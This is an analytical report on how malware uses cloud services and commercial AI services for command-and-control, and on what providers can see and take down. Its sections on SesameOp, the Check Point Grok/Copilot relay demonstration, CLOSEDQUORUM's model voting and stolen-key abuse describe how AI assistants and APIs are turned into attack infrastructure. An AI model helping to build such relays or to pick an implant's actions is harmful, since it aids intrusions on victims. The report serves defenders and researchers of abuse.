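# Provider responsibility when general-purpose AI is used as attacker infrastructure

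## What command-and-control is and why attackers run it through ordinary services

Command-and-control (C2) is the channel through which an attacker sends orders to infected machines and receives results. It connects a malicious program on the victim's machine, called an implant, to what has traditionally been a server that the attacker owns or rents. Attackers have long replaced or shielded that server with services that anyone can sign up for: social networks, cloud storage, messaging apps, and paste sites, where users post plain text. Since 2025 they have also used commercial AI services. The attacker is usually a customer of the service, which works as designed and has not been broken into. Well before AI companies did, cloud and messaging companies faced questions about what they can notice, what they should stop, and what they should answer for.

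### What an implant sends and receives

Getting malicious code onto a machine gains an attacker little by itself. *Command & Control* (Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja, 2014) describes command-and-control (C2) as the stage at which attackers start to profit from the intrusion. The malicious code makes contact from inside the victim's network, fetches instructions and returns whatever it has collected. An attacker can use this channel to operate the machine as if sitting at its keyboard, install more malware, spread to other machines or flood a website with traffic. Attackers commonly send stolen files out through the same channel.

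Defenders have good reasons to concentrate on the command-and-control channel. A defensive tool has to catch a break-in as it happens, but the channel has to keep working afterwards, so a single slip by the attacker at any later time can expose it. The security firm Mandiant reported that in 2012 intruders stayed in a network for a median of 243 days, and victims discovered only 37% of the intrusions themselves. Gardiner and colleagues cite these figures with reservations about the sample. Defenders who cut the channel before any data leaves keep their most valuable assets. Even after a theft, they can use the channel to learn what the attackers took and sometimes who they are.

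A dedicated C2 server is the attacker's weak point because it has a network address, and often a domain name, that no legitimate user needs. Researchers who identify these can add them to a blocklist, and firewalls that use the list will refuse the connection. Police can also seize the server. Dutch authorities seized the servers behind a botnet of 17 million devices (infected machines under common control), SecurityWeek reported in June 2026.

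Attackers respond by using an address until it appears on blocklists and then moving to another, which takes money and effort but works. Gardiner and colleagues cite Google research on a related kind of server, which infects visitors to a web page. The median domain in that research lasted two and a half hours. Dedicated servers are still common. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 14,952 botnet C2 servers between January and June 2026. That was 30% fewer than in the previous six months, but the drop followed two periods of steep growth and only returned the total to its early 2024 level, so it is weak evidence that attackers are abandoning such servers.

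Renting the server from a large cloud company already makes it harder to block. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025) examines a C2 server that ran on an address belonging to Microsoft. A defender can block that one address, but the attacker can quickly set up another server at a nearby address, and few organisations can block the whole range without losing legitimate services they depend on.

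### The early cases, 2009 to 2015

Attackers then began to do without a server, or at least without a visible one. In August 2009 Jose Nazario, a researcher at the security company Arbor Networks, was investigating attacks that had knocked Twitter offline when he found an account posting single lines of unreadable text. The lines were encoded and directed infected computers to malware updates. Robertson (2009), in *Hacker used Twitter to control infected PCs*, put the number of infected computers at a couple of hundred, mostly in Brazil. Twitter suspended the account.

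The Register's *Twitter transformed into botnet command channel* (2009) describes what appeared to be the first known botnet controlled through Twitter, though operators had used chat networks in a similar way before. According to the article, attackers do this because their own control channels would cost money to maintain and leave clues for the police. The infected machines read the account through its public feed, which required no login, so Twitter could suspend the account but had no customer records for the machines reading it.

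A year later, *How Attackers Use Social Networks for Command and Control Operations* (Prince, 2010) still described the tactic as "quite rare". By 2015 attackers were using cloud storage too. MITRE ATT&CK's entry on two-way use of web services (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists two implants that security firms described in 2015. LOWBALL ran its C2 through Dropbox, and one version of CloudDuke exchanged commands and stolen data with its operators through a Microsoft OneDrive account.

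### Why a shared service suits an attacker

The first reason attackers use ordinary services is cover. Machines in an office probably contact Google or Microsoft all day, so an implant that does the same barely changes the pattern of traffic. MITRE ATT&CK's *Web Service* (2017) adds that these providers commonly encrypt their connections, which hides the content from anyone watching the network.

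The second difficulty is blocking. A defender can block a dedicated C2 server without harming anyone, but blocking Google Drive stops colleagues from working. Lists of malicious addresses have the same problem on a larger scale, because listing a popular service would set off false alarms at every customer, according to Recorded Future's *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023). Many small firms do not filter at all. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that the C2 step of an attack on a small or medium-sized firm succeeds 90% of the time, with a range of 80% to 100%. This is a modelling judgement that covers C2 of every kind, based on the reasoning that such firms let almost all outbound web traffic through and that legitimate cloud services are among the last things they would block.

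Recorded Future, a security company, notes that attackers who use ordinary services also save on hosting and registration fees, have less to install, and get the reliability the provider built for its paying customers. New accounts receive little vetting, and the attacker can delete the page when the operation is over.

Using an ordinary service also makes the attacker dependent on it. The service may lack a function that the implant needs, and an organisation that has no use for the service can block it. Large providers employ teams to look for abuse, which the attacker would not face on their own server.

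How many attackers make this trade-off depends on what one counts. Recorded Future examined more than 400 malware families (groups of related programs) in data from 2021 and 2022 and found that 25% abused a legitimate service somewhere in their infrastructure. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Yao, Fuller and colleagues randomly drew 1,000 Windows malware samples from each year from 2020 to 2022 from VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for scanning. They found that 86.6% of the 3,000 samples communicated only with attackers' own servers, 12.2% only with web services, and 1.2% with both. The two studies' shares need not agree, because Recorded Future counted each family once however many copies circulated, and its set leaned towards threats it already knew. Only a minority of the malware in either study used legitimate services, but the samples that relied on web services alone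 rose from 53 per thousand in 2020 to 173 in 2022.

In its *2025 Year in Review*, Recorded Future expects attackers to keep using legitimate services to blend in. It also says that AI was not yet widely observed in attackers' infrastructure, so the AI cases are a small, recent part of a much older practice.

### Dead drops, one-way channels and two-way channels

The share of C2 traffic that passes through a service varies, and so does the provider's power to interrupt it. MITRE ATT&CK distinguishes three patterns.

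A dead drop resolver is content on a public service that tells an implant where its real C2 server is. The name comes from espionage, where one agent leaves a message in an agreed hiding place for another to collect. MITRE ATT&CK's entry on the technique (2020) lists Vidar, a program that steals passwords and other data, which has looked up its server's address on Telegram and on the gaming platform Steam. Some components of MiniDuke, an older espionage tool, used Twitter for the same purpose. This technique helps hide the server from an analyst who takes the malware apart, and it lets the attacker change servers by editing a post. The platform records little more than a short text and a series of visits, because the orders and the stolen data travel elsewhere.

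In one-way communication, the service carries the orders themselves. If the attacker wants results, they return through a different channel. MITRE ATT&CK gives the example of HAMMERTOSS. One variant of this malware checked a different Twitter account for instructions each day, so suspending a single account interrupted very little.

In two-way communication, both the attacker's orders and the implant's results pass through the service. An implant might read a shared document and write its answer into the same document, or post a comment on a forum. The provider holds the most evidence in this arrangement and can disrupt the operation most, because removing the account closes the channel in both directions.

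Attackers use these services for more than C2. Among the malware families that misused a service in Recorded Future's data, 47% used it to send out stolen data, 29% to run full two-way C2, 27% to deliver further malware, and 24% as a dead drop. Many families did more than one of these.

Attackers also combine channels so that no single company can cut them off. Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers, used four: the Solana cryptocurrency's public ledger, the BitTorrent file-sharing network, the titles of Google Calendar events, and rented servers. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how the security company, working with Google and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation, disrupted all four at once on 26 May 2026. If they had closed only the calendar channel, the operators could have recovered through the other three.

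### What a provider controls and what it sees

Yao and colleagues divide the traces of abuse on a service into identities, such as accounts, user names and API keys, and assets, such as files and posts. An API key is the secret string that identifies a paying account when software calls a service. Most of what a provider can do follows from this division.

- **Content.** The provider deletes the file or post. This is the narrowest measure, and an attacker who still has the account can upload the item again.
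- **Account.** The provider suspends the customer, which removes everything stored there and the ability to add more. The attacker's next move is to register again.
- **Key.** The provider disables the string that the implant presents. Any program that uses the same key stops working too, whoever runs it.
- **Feature.** The provider restricts or withdraws a function, or demands a login for it. This can end a whole method of abuse, but every legitimate user of the function feels it.

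The last of these matters most where a service doesn't ask users to identify themselves. Yao and colleagues found malware using eight websites that report a visitor's network address, location or local time. Because the malware used no account and uploaded no file, there was nothing to suspend or delete. They recommend that such sites require users to identify themselves.

A provider has different information from a network defender. It may know the customer's stated name and contact details, the payment method, the source address, time and size of each request, and the data in storage. Traffic is often encrypted in transit but decrypted at the provider's servers, so the provider can often read content that is hidden from the victim's firewall. But a free account has no payment record, the name may be false, and the attacker may encrypt content before uploading it. For example, RIFLESPINE,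 an implant listed in MITRE ATT&CK, fetched its commands from an encrypted file on Google Drive.

The provider does not see the infected machine. A request from an implant may look like a request from any other program, and only someone with access to the victim's computer or a copy of the malware can tell the difference. That person may also find an API key that links the malware to an account with the provider. When Yao and colleagues analysed a LOWBALL sample, their system traced two malicious programs on Dropbox to one API key. If defenders report the key, the provider can identify which account to examine. Recorded Future advises defenders to contact providers because only the provider can effectively stop the abuse on its platform.

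### Who is who in an AI service

Dropbox builds its product, runs it and usually deals with the customer. With an AI service, several companies often split this work, and "AI provider" can mean any company that gives others access to a model. Each company then has only some of the controls and evidence.

| Party | What it does | What it can cut off | What it normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model | Access through its own service; very little once others have downloaded the model | Nothing of what happens on other companies' servers, unless they share it |
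| Host | Runs the model and answers requests | Keys, accounts, stored files, features | Requests, answers, network addresses, stored data |
| Reseller | Sells access that it buys from a host | Its own customers' access | Customers' names and payments; their requests, if these pass through its systems |
| Application builder | Puts a model inside its own product | Its users' accounts, the product's functions | What users do in the product |
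| Key owner | Holds the account that the key identifies | The key | The bill and the usage records |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops and hosts its models, and Microsoft hosts them too. In other cases the roles are completely separate. LAMEHUG, an implant listed in MITRE ATT&CK, obtained commands from a Qwen model through the interface of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing and running models. Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops Qwen, had no account to suspend because the model was accessed through Hugging Face.

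Resellers and application builders add another layer between the host and the person responsible. The host may see a single key for thousands of people's requests, and disabling it would cut off all of them. Hosting companies have the same problem with dedicated C2 servers. Spamhaus attributes high numbers of these servers on a network partly to the network's own poor identity checks and partly to its failure to make sure that resellers check their customers.

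The key's owner may also be a victim. A key works for whoever holds it, so an attacker who copies one from a company's computer can send requests in that company's name and at its expense. Payment records and identity checks then lead to the owner, not the attacker. Disabling the key stops the implant but also the owner's own software, so a provider that acts without warning may interrupt a legitimate business that didn't know its key had been stolen. Attackers use stolen accounts in the same way. In the campaign that MITRE ATT&CK lists as APT41 DUST, attackers ran C2 through compromised Google Workspace accounts, and Glassworm's operators used developers' stolen credentials to plant malicious code in more than 300 GitHub repositories.

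## Three ways malware uses an AI service

Malware can use an AI service in three ways. As a storage relay, the service holds messages between the attacker and the implant, and nobody runs the model. As a browsing relay, an AI assistant opens pages on the attacker's website for the implant and returns their contents. As a decision source, the service runs a model whose answers determine what the implant does next. Each use gives the provider different evidence and different ways to stop it. The known cases also carry very different weight, since they include attacks on real organisations, malware that nobody has seen in use, a seller's advertisement and one laboratory test.

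### Storage relay: SesameOp

In July 2025 Microsoft's incident response team investigated an intrusion at an organisation where the attackers had already been present for several months. Microsoft concluded that the attack's purpose was long-term espionage, and published its findings in November 2025.

The attackers had planted several malicious programs that passed commands to one another inside the network, but they still needed a link to the outside. The investigators found that link, a backdoor they named SesameOp, by looking for software development tools that were loading unusual files. A backdoor is a program that gives an intruder lasting access, and this one communicated with its operator through OpenAI's Assistants API.

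An application programming interface (API) lets a program use another company's service. OpenAI's Assistants API let developers build custom assistants on OpenAI's models. It stored the assistants' names and descriptions, the messages in each conversation, and collections of reference documents in each developer's account. The SesameOp malware and its operators used these records to leave messages for each other.

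The implant carried a key to an OpenAI account. On first contact it created a document collection named after the infected machine. It then read the account's list of assistants, where a label on each entry indicated whether to wait or collect an order. The implant fetched each order as an encrypted message, deleted it from the account and ran it on the victim's machine. It then encrypted the output, posted it as a new message and added an entry to the list to mark the result as ready.

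OpenAI was in effect providing file storage, and CloudDuke had used OneDrive for similar two-way communication a decade earlier. Microsoft found no vulnerability or misconfiguration behind the abuse. The attackers used functions that OpenAI had built for its customers, in an API the company was due to retire in August 2026.

Microsoft passed its findings to OpenAI, and the two companies investigated together. OpenAI identified and disabled one API key and the account behind it. The review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had used none of OpenAI's models.

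The model never received a request, so it had nothing to refuse, and a prompt filter had no input or output to inspect. If OpenAI had scanned the stored messages, it would have found only encrypted text, and the orders disappeared from the account once the implant had read them.

OpenAI had other evidence. The account kept creating and deleting assistants without using any of them. Its document collections were labelled with computer names, and the requests probably came from the network of an organisation unconnected to the account holder. None of this is conclusive. A developer testing a new product also creates and deletes assistants, and a small number of calls attracts little attention.

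The malware sample was decisive because it contained the key, and it came from the victim's network. Microsoft's advice to defenders also starts with the victim's network. It includes a search that lists the programs on an organisation's machines that contact OpenAI's API. A tool with no AI features would stand out in that list, whereas OpenAI cannot readily tell which program on a machine sent a request.

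Microsoft says the attackers are believed to have used the account, but does not say whether they opened it themselves or took it over from someone else.

### Browsing relay: the Check Point demonstration

SesameOp depended on a key, which OpenAI could disable. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (February 2026) describes a channel that needs neither a key nor an account. Researchers at Check Point, a security company, demonstrated it in a laboratory test with two AI assistants, xAI's Grok and Microsoft Copilot. They wrote the malicious program and built the attacker's website themselves, and they presented the method as something attackers could use.

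They looked for assistants that anyone could use without logging in and that could open a web page of the user's choosing and pass information in both directions. Grok and Copilot met both conditions.

The test program collected basic facts about its host machine and put them in the address of a page on the researchers' website, which posed as a fan club for Siamese cats. It then opened the assistant in a hidden browser window and asked for a summary of that page. When the assistant fetched the page, the website received the facts. The page contained a command to open the Windows calculator. The assistant included the command in its answer, and the program ran it. Check Point notes that a real attacker could use the same channel to send further malware or any other instruction.

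The victim's firewall would record a visit to Grok or Copilot but not to the attacker's website, because the assistant fetches that page for the implant.

An anonymous visitor has no account to suspend or key to revoke, so the provider lacks the usual ways to shut off access. The same was true of the location-reporting websites that Yao and colleagues studied.

The provider can still refuse to fetch the attacker's website, though attackers are used to replacing addresses. Check Point recommends that providers require users to log in, tighten the rules on what an assistant may fetch, and give business customers more control over which outside pages it opens. A login requirement would give the provider an account to suspend, although the attacker could register another.

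The provider has much more to examine than OpenAI had with SesameOp, because the model runs and the request, the page address, the page and the answer all pass through the provider's systems. The services already limited the kinds of address that the assistant would open, and some tried to block obviously sensitive data. These safeguards did not prevent the test.

The AI provider is also well placed to connect the infected machine's request with the attacker's website, since it handles both. But a single request to summarise a page about cats is not suspicious, so the provider would probably need to notice repeated requests for the same obscure page or hear from a victim.

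Check Point, which reported its findings to Microsoft and xAI, argues that any AI service able to open web pages has similar potential for abuse, especially if it accepts anonymous users. The researchers demonstrated this on two services, and extending the claim to others is a reasonable inference because the method requires so little.

### Decision source: CLOSEDQUORUM

With either kind of relay, a person can still write all the orders. When malware uses the AI service as a decision source, the model writes some of them. The implant sends the model a short description of the infected machine, such as its installed software and its user's role, and acts on the answer.

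Check Point distinguishes malware that calls a model through an API from malware that has a model packed into it. A packed model needs no AI provider, so no provider can observe it or switch it off. But it makes the malware bulky and hard to update, so Check Point expects attackers to prefer an API.

CLOSEDQUORUM, a program built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, uses the API design. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), published in September 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes it as the first publicly documented Windows implant to hand this kind of control to commercial models. Once installed, the program needs no further commands from a person and no C2 server belonging to the attacker.

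It can consult up to four models: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini. The program queries them one after another, treats each answer as a vote and carries out the action with the most votes. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) adds that DeepSeek's answer decides a tie. The options include:

- running three theft functions at the same time;
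- hiding malicious code inside another program;
- making sure that the implant stays on the machine;
- moving to other machines, for which the sample contained no working code.

The models therefore choose from a short menu that the developer wrote in advance. Check Point said in February that ordinary decision rules could easily reproduce much of what AI-driven malware did, and the same objection could be made here because the menu is so short. Fetterman instead sees the significance in the labour that the attacker saves. A human operator has to sleep and can attend to only so many machines, while an implant that consults a model can keep working unattended.

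Using several models also guards against failure, because if one model refuses or does not respond, the others can still produce a decision. If all of them fail, the implant takes no action, waits and tries again. Refusals can therefore halt it if every model it consults refuses. Talos lists other weaknesses of commercial services, including usage limits and answers in the wrong format.

Talos has a sample of CLOSEDQUORUM but no confirmation that anyone has deployed it. The publicly distributed version contains placeholder API keys and a dummy reporting address, so the researchers never saw the whole process run and worked out the decision loop by reading the program's code. Development versions show that the author could insert real keys when building a copy, but it is unknown whose keys a working copy would have carried. Talos also connected the author to posts on criminal forums about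 payment-card fraud, so the author's intentions appear criminal.

If someone deployed the implant, each provider would receive a request for a decision and return one answer, without seeing the other votes or the action the implant took. If one provider disabled its key, the implant could still use the remaining models.

There is better evidence on the infected machine. Talos advises defenders to look for combinations of behaviour, because many legitimate programs contact one of these AI services, but far fewer contact several and also access the part of Windows that holds login credentials. A provider sees only the contact with its own service.

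### Models with a smaller role: x47.c and ToxNetV2

Other malware leaves fewer decisions to a model. *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a botnet that a seller called WraithTools advertised in August 2026 for between $200 and $950. The most expensive package includes a module that uses Grok to assess the infected machine and choose from preset actions that help the malware persist and remain hidden. If the calls to Grok fail, the module uses locally stored rules instead.

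Because of that fallback, the botnet would keep running without Grok if xAI disabled the key. The CLOSEDQUORUM implant, by contrast, does nothing useful without a response from at least one model.

Qrator Research Labs drew its published findings about x47.c, a product offered for sale, from the seller's advertisement, technical documentation, screenshots and follow-up messages. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and Qrator found no test results to support another advertised feature, a set of modes for getting past website protection. The description of the Grok module should be treated with the same caution.

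Joe Security's *ToxNetV2* examines a sample from August 2026 in which the person running the botnet gets advice from an AI model. The controller sends information about the botnet to a GLM-5.2 model through NVIDIA's NIM service, which the infected machines never contact. The program turns parts of the answer into proposed actions and holds the more serious ones until the operator approves them.

This changes what the host can learn from a request's network address. CLOSEDQUORUM's requests would come from victims' machines, so an investigator could use the addresses to find and warn the victims. ToxNetV2's requests come from the controller, so their addresses may lead towards the attacker but do not directly identify the infected machines.

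### NIK C2 and the use of stolen keys

NIK C2, a set of attack tools that Cisco Talos observed in the wild, can send AI requests with a key that belongs to the victim (Raghuprasad, 2026). Its implant can record keystrokes, steal passwords and lock the screen for ransom. The operator can also write a prompt in a control panel. The implant sends the prompt to OpenAI from the victim's machine and returns the answer, so the operator can analyse stolen data during the intrusion.

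A human operator remains in charge and sends orders through the attacker's own servers. NIK C2 is therefore not strictly a decision source, although the model's analysis may well influence what the operator does next. If OpenAI cut off the requests, the attacker would lose the analysis but keep control of the machine.

Talos found an active server whose security certificate carried the same project name as the implant, and identified at least three versions of the malware. It therefore has moderate confidence that NIK C2 is a fully functional tool. This is better evidence of use than there is for CLOSEDQUORUM or x47.c, but it does not show how many machines the server controlled.

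The operator can supply an OpenAI key along with the prompt. *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that if the operator leaves it out, the implant looks for a key in the infected machine's settings and uses that one. Talos considers this design deliberate. OpenAI then charges the victim, and its access logs show the victim's key.

When a thief copies a key to another computer, the provider may notice requests arriving from an unfamiliar place. NIK C2 avoids this by using the key on the machine where it found it. The account, payment method and network address all belong to the victim, and Talos concludes that the records contain no trace attributable to the attacker. OpenAI might still notice that the prompts differ from the victim's normal ones, particularly if they contain stolen passwords, but only if it examined their content or the pattern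 of use.

*CARBONATO* (2026), by the security company ThreatDown, describes a botnet that installs an unmodified open-source AI agent on the machines it infects, with a page of instructions to carry out tasks received through Telegram and to collect credentials. ThreatDown reconstructed the operation from an archive of the botnet's software that the attackers had left exposed online. Because Telegram carries the orders, an AI company that looked only for command-and-control (C2) messages would miss the agent's part in the attack.

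Sometimes the attacker wants to spend the victim's money. The seller of x47.c advertises a command that takes a valid key for OpenAI, xAI or a compatible service and repeatedly sends billable requests. The requests go straight to the AI provider, so the victim's website can keep working while its AI features run out of credit. The botnet also steals login tokens for AI websites, but its documentation does not show that it can turn them into keys for this command.

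Attackers can run up large charges on a stolen key. Mascellino's articles link to a report that attackers stole a key from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and used up $600,000 in AI credits. Qrator advises customers to revoke exposed keys, compare their bills with legitimate use, and set limits on spending and automatic top-ups. A customer that checks its bill is often better placed than the provider to recognise unauthorised charges. With NIK C2, the extra charge could be small because the operator may need only a few answers.

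### The 2025 precursors: LAMEHUG and PROMPTFLUX

Attackers had put a model into working malware, LAMEHUG, more than a year before Talos described CLOSEDQUORUM. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, identified LAMEHUG in July 2025 in an active attack, in which Ukrainian government officials were emailed a file disguised as a ministry document. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) calls it the first known malware to integrate AI directly into its attack workflow and attributes it to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. CERT-UA had only moderate confidence in that link, according to its alert, quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*.

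LAMEHUG sent written descriptions of tasks to the Qwen model on Hugging Face, which returned commands that collected information about the machine and copied documents. The attackers had already chosen the tasks, so the model determined only how to carry them out. CLOSEDQUORUM would leave more to the model's judgement.

Google tracks the same malware as PROMPTSTEAL, and Field Effect's *Google Threat Intelligence Group reports on adversaries weaponizing AI tools* reports that it too likely relied on stolen access, in the form of API tokens, which work much like keys. If so, Hugging Face's account records would have led to another victim.

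PROMPTFLUX called Google's Gemini to try to modify itself and avoid detection, so the model's answers affected the malware's code more than what it did next. In *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, Larsen reports that his team at Google classed PROMPTFLUX as experimental and PROMPTSTEAL as part of live operations. PROMPTFLUX carried its prompts and API keys inside the program, so anyone who obtained a copy could report the keys. Google both hosted the model and employed the researchers who studied the malware.

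Mandiant (2026) reports that during 2026 attackers moved from asking chatbots for help to letting AI systems take part in running attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes growing use of frameworks in which several AI agents work together. However, attackers can run these frameworks on their own computers, so the trend does not establish how often malware on victims' machines queries a commercial model. The public evidence for that practice consists of one confirmed campaign, LAMEHUG, and a handful of samples and offers for sale.

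### What the provider can see and shut off

| Use | What the provider sees | What it can shut off | Who owns the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage relay | The key, network addresses, the timing of requests and the stored records, which may be encrypted; no prompts or answers | The key, the account and the stored records | The attacker, or someone whose account or key the attacker has taken over; Microsoft does not say which applied to SesameOp |
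| Browsing relay | The request, the page address, the page's content and the answer; no customer details if the visitor is anonymous | Fetching from the attacker's website, anonymous access, or the browsing function | Nobody, if the assistant works without a login |
| Decision source | The prompt and the model's answer; not what the implant does with the answer | The key and the account; the model may also refuse, but the implant may turn to another model or to built-in rules | The attacker, or a victim whose key the attacker uses |

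## How a takedown works and how long it takes

In a takedown, a provider removes content, or disables a key or account, used in an attack. This can be quick, but first someone has to obtain the malware, work out which account or item it depends on, collect evidence and report it. The provider then has to check the report. With SesameOp, Microsoft did most of this work before OpenAI disabled the key.

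Yao and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They built a tool, Marsea, to automate the middle of this process, and then reported their findings to the providers. They studied file-sharing, paste, messaging and similar services, not AI services, but an AI provider that receives a report about a key or a stored file goes through much the same steps.

### From a sample to a report

Yao and colleagues count a malicious program as detected when it is first submitted to VirusTotal. They call the time from the creation of the abused content to that submission the response delay, although there may be nothing to respond to until someone recognises the program as malware. Even a provider with an excellent abuse team can do little to shorten this delay unless it searches for the content itself.

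Once someone has a sample, they need to find the account or item behind it. The SesameOp sample made this easy because it contained an OpenAI key. Zusy, a malware family that stored settings for a cryptocurrency miner in a Pastebin post, contained only a short identifier, not the author's user name or the text of the post. The researchers had to reconstruct the program's request to Pastebin to find the post and its owner.

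Running the malware and watching what it does often fails, because it may not run in a test environment or may stop when the content it needs has gone. Marsea addresses this by feeding the program placeholder data in place of the missing reply and exploring the paths it could then take. The researchers tested the tool on 20 samples they had also analysed by hand. Ordinary execution revealed 5 of the 43 abusive uses of a service in those samples, and Marsea found 40.

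Malware that connects to a service isn't necessarily abusing it, because malware often contacts a well-known website just to check that the machine is online. Netskope, a cloud security company, supplied 7,000 samples that it suspected of abusing such services, and 32% of them only made this check. Other malware downloads legitimate open-source software from GitHub, where removing the project would hurt its ordinary users and barely affect the attacker.

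Proving abuse requires linking a malware sample to a particular account or item and showing what the malware does with it. Marsea traces data from the service to what the malware does next, such as saving a file, running it or connecting to a new address. Without such a tool, an analyst has to do this by hand for each sample.

The reporting process can then delay the takedown. In slides for an August 2023 conference talk, Yao and colleagues say they had to report by email, a single button, a multiple-choice form or a free-text form, depending on the service. They reported each item separately. Google gave them no way to attach their proof, so whoever reviewed the report had to start again without it.

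Some providers kept the researchers informed and answered their questions, while others accepted a report and did not involve them further. Yao and colleagues recommend the first approach, which lets the person who analysed the malware help with the investigation, but their results do not show that it is faster. GitHub communicated with them but took 103 days to begin investigating, while Pastebin, which offered only a reporting form, responded in one day on average.

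### Checking the report and removing the content

The provider may find only a few lines of meaningless text at the reported address, and has to decide whether they are part of an attack and who owns the account. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with domain names. A registrar can suspend a domain that a criminal bought for phishing. If the criminal has instead broken into a legitimate website, suspending the domain also cuts off the site's visitors, so the hosting company or site owner needs to remove the malicious pages. An AI provider faces a similar choice when an attacker uses a stolen API key.

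Removing the original may leave copies available elsewhere. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) examines attackers who copied legitimate software modules written in the Go programming language, added malicious code and published the results on GitHub. Google runs a public service that keeps copies of Go modules so developers can rebuild their software from the same code. In June 2025 the researchers found that 74 of the malicious projects had disappeared from GitHub, but Google's service still supplied all 74 in July.

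Bae and Yagemann also report a much larger comparison, in which at least 99.4% of 1,586 modules missing from GitHub had been available from Google's service. But they checked Google's service in July and GitHub in August, so the comparison does not show how many copies outlived the originals. In the smaller test of 74 modules, they made the checks in the right order. After they reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 projects and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions.

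Disabling an API key is simpler in this respect because the host can reject every later request that uses it, but the attacker may still have other keys.

### What Marsea found

Yao and colleagues ran Marsea on 10,000 samples, 3,000 chosen at random from VirusTotal and 7,000 from Netskope. They identified 893 malicious programs, from 97 families, that abused 29 services. Of these programs, 430 (48%) still had usable content online, which the researchers traced to 129 separate items, such as files, posts and channels.

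On average, 253 days passed between the creation of an item and the first submission of the malware that used it. This figure covers only the 129 items that were still online, so it leaves out anything that providers or attackers had removed. It is also a poor guide to a typical case, because two services raise it. The 27 items on GitHub averaged 583 days and the 10 on Dropbox 813 days, while the remaining 92 averaged only about 95 days. For a few items the delay was negative, because the attacker created the content after someone had submitted the malware.

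The researchers reported all 129 items. Their paper gives 65 removals, or 50%, while Georgia Tech's *Playing Hide and Seek with a New Breed of Malware*, published in September 2023, gives 79.8%. The conference slides show that providers had by then removed 103 of the same 129 items. Georgia Tech also describes the result as purging nearly 80% of the malware discovered, which is misleading because the percentage refers to items on the services, not to the 893 programs, and deleting a file from Google Drive does not clean an infected computer.

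| Service | Average response time | Items reported | Removed, according to the paper | Removed, according to the August 2023 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastebin | 1 day | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Discord | 2 days | 21 | 17 | 19 |
| Dropbox | 11 days | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GitHub | 103 days | 27 | 1 | 16 |
| Google | 138 days | 42 | 11 | 31 |
| All 15 services | | 129 | 65 (50%) | 103 (79.8%) |

Most of the later removals came from Google and GitHub, which also accounted for 22 of the 26 items still online. The 50% figure therefore largely reflected slow queues at those two companies at the time of writing. The other services had already removed 53 of the 60 items reported to them.

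Yao and colleagues observe that the more popular providers took longer. Popularity is probably not the whole explanation, because Blogspot, which Google also owns, responded in five days and removed all four items reported to it. Twitter replied within three days but did not remove the one item reported to it. Many of these counts are very small, and they reflect how each company treated one group of academic researchers.

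Reports about websites that distribute malware have produced faster results. abuse.ch runs URLhaus, a public database of such sites, and reports them to their hosting companies. abuse.ch's *Measuring Abuse Desks Average Reaction Time* (2018) covers 38,924 reports and gives an average of three days and two and a half hours from report to removal. According to Help Net Security's *Most hosting providers take too long to remove malware distribution sites*, the 15 fastest hosts took less than an hour and a quarter on average, and the slowest took more than ten days.

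Reports that point to a file are easier to check, since a reviewer can download the file and scan it. A Pastebin post full of encoded text isn't evidence of abuse until someone connects it to a malware sample. An AI provider has a similar problem when it has a suspicious API key but no sample.

The 2018 average was not a stable benchmark, because a few months later abuse.ch (2019) found that malware sites stayed active for more than eight days on average. The total number of takedown notices has since grown to more than 4 million, according to URLhaus' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Providers need a way to handle reports in bulk, because the one-by-one process that Yao and colleagues went through would not work at anything close to this volume.

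### Where the time went with Zusy

The Zusy case gives a rough idea of where the delay occurs. Someone using the name "anthrax_" created the Pastebin post on 19 December 2021, and the malware was first submitted to VirusTotal 21 days later. Yao and colleagues report a post-detection window, the time from first submission to takedown, of 108 days. On these figures, the post was available for 129 days, about 84% of them after detection.

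The end date is somewhat uncertain because Yao and colleagues measure the window in two ways. They first define it as ending with the takedown, but later calculate it up to the attacker's last update of the content. The second method cannot produce 108 days for Zusy, because the attacker last changed the post on the day it was created, before anyone had submitted the malware. The figure fits only the first definition, which would put the removal at around 27 April 2022.

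However, the paper gives no removal date, and the authors say the post was still online when they began their research. The 108 days may run only to the day they checked. If so, the actual period was longer, and even more of the post's time online came after detection.

The same confusion affects the averages for whole services. Yao and colleagues give an average post-detection window of minus 49 days, which means that attackers had typically stopped editing an item before anyone submitted the malware. The figure therefore can't measure how quickly providers removed content. GitHub was an exception. Attackers there last updated their items an average of 173 days after detection, so they were still maintaining content that someone could have found by searching VirusTotal.

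Pastebin removed the Zusy post after the researchers sent their proof. If it took its usual time of about a day, its response accounted for very little of the 108 days. Most of the delay must have come earlier, while the sample was on VirusTotal but nobody had traced it to the post and told Pastebin. A rule that only set a deadline for answering reports would have changed little in this case.

The post had 796 views, so Yao and colleagues estimate up to 796 victims. The true number was probably lower, because one infected machine can view a post many times and web crawlers add more views. Their estimate of up to 909,788 victims across 33 items has the same weakness, and almost all of that total comes from the view counts of five Pastebin posts.

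Once Pastebin knew which account to examine, it could remove more than the reported post. Yao and colleagues started with one post used by another malware family, Ursu, and found 46 more from the same user. One of these led to a second user with 30 posts. Pastebin removed all 76 additional posts, which the researchers would otherwise have had to trace through separate malware samples.

### Searching before anyone reports the content

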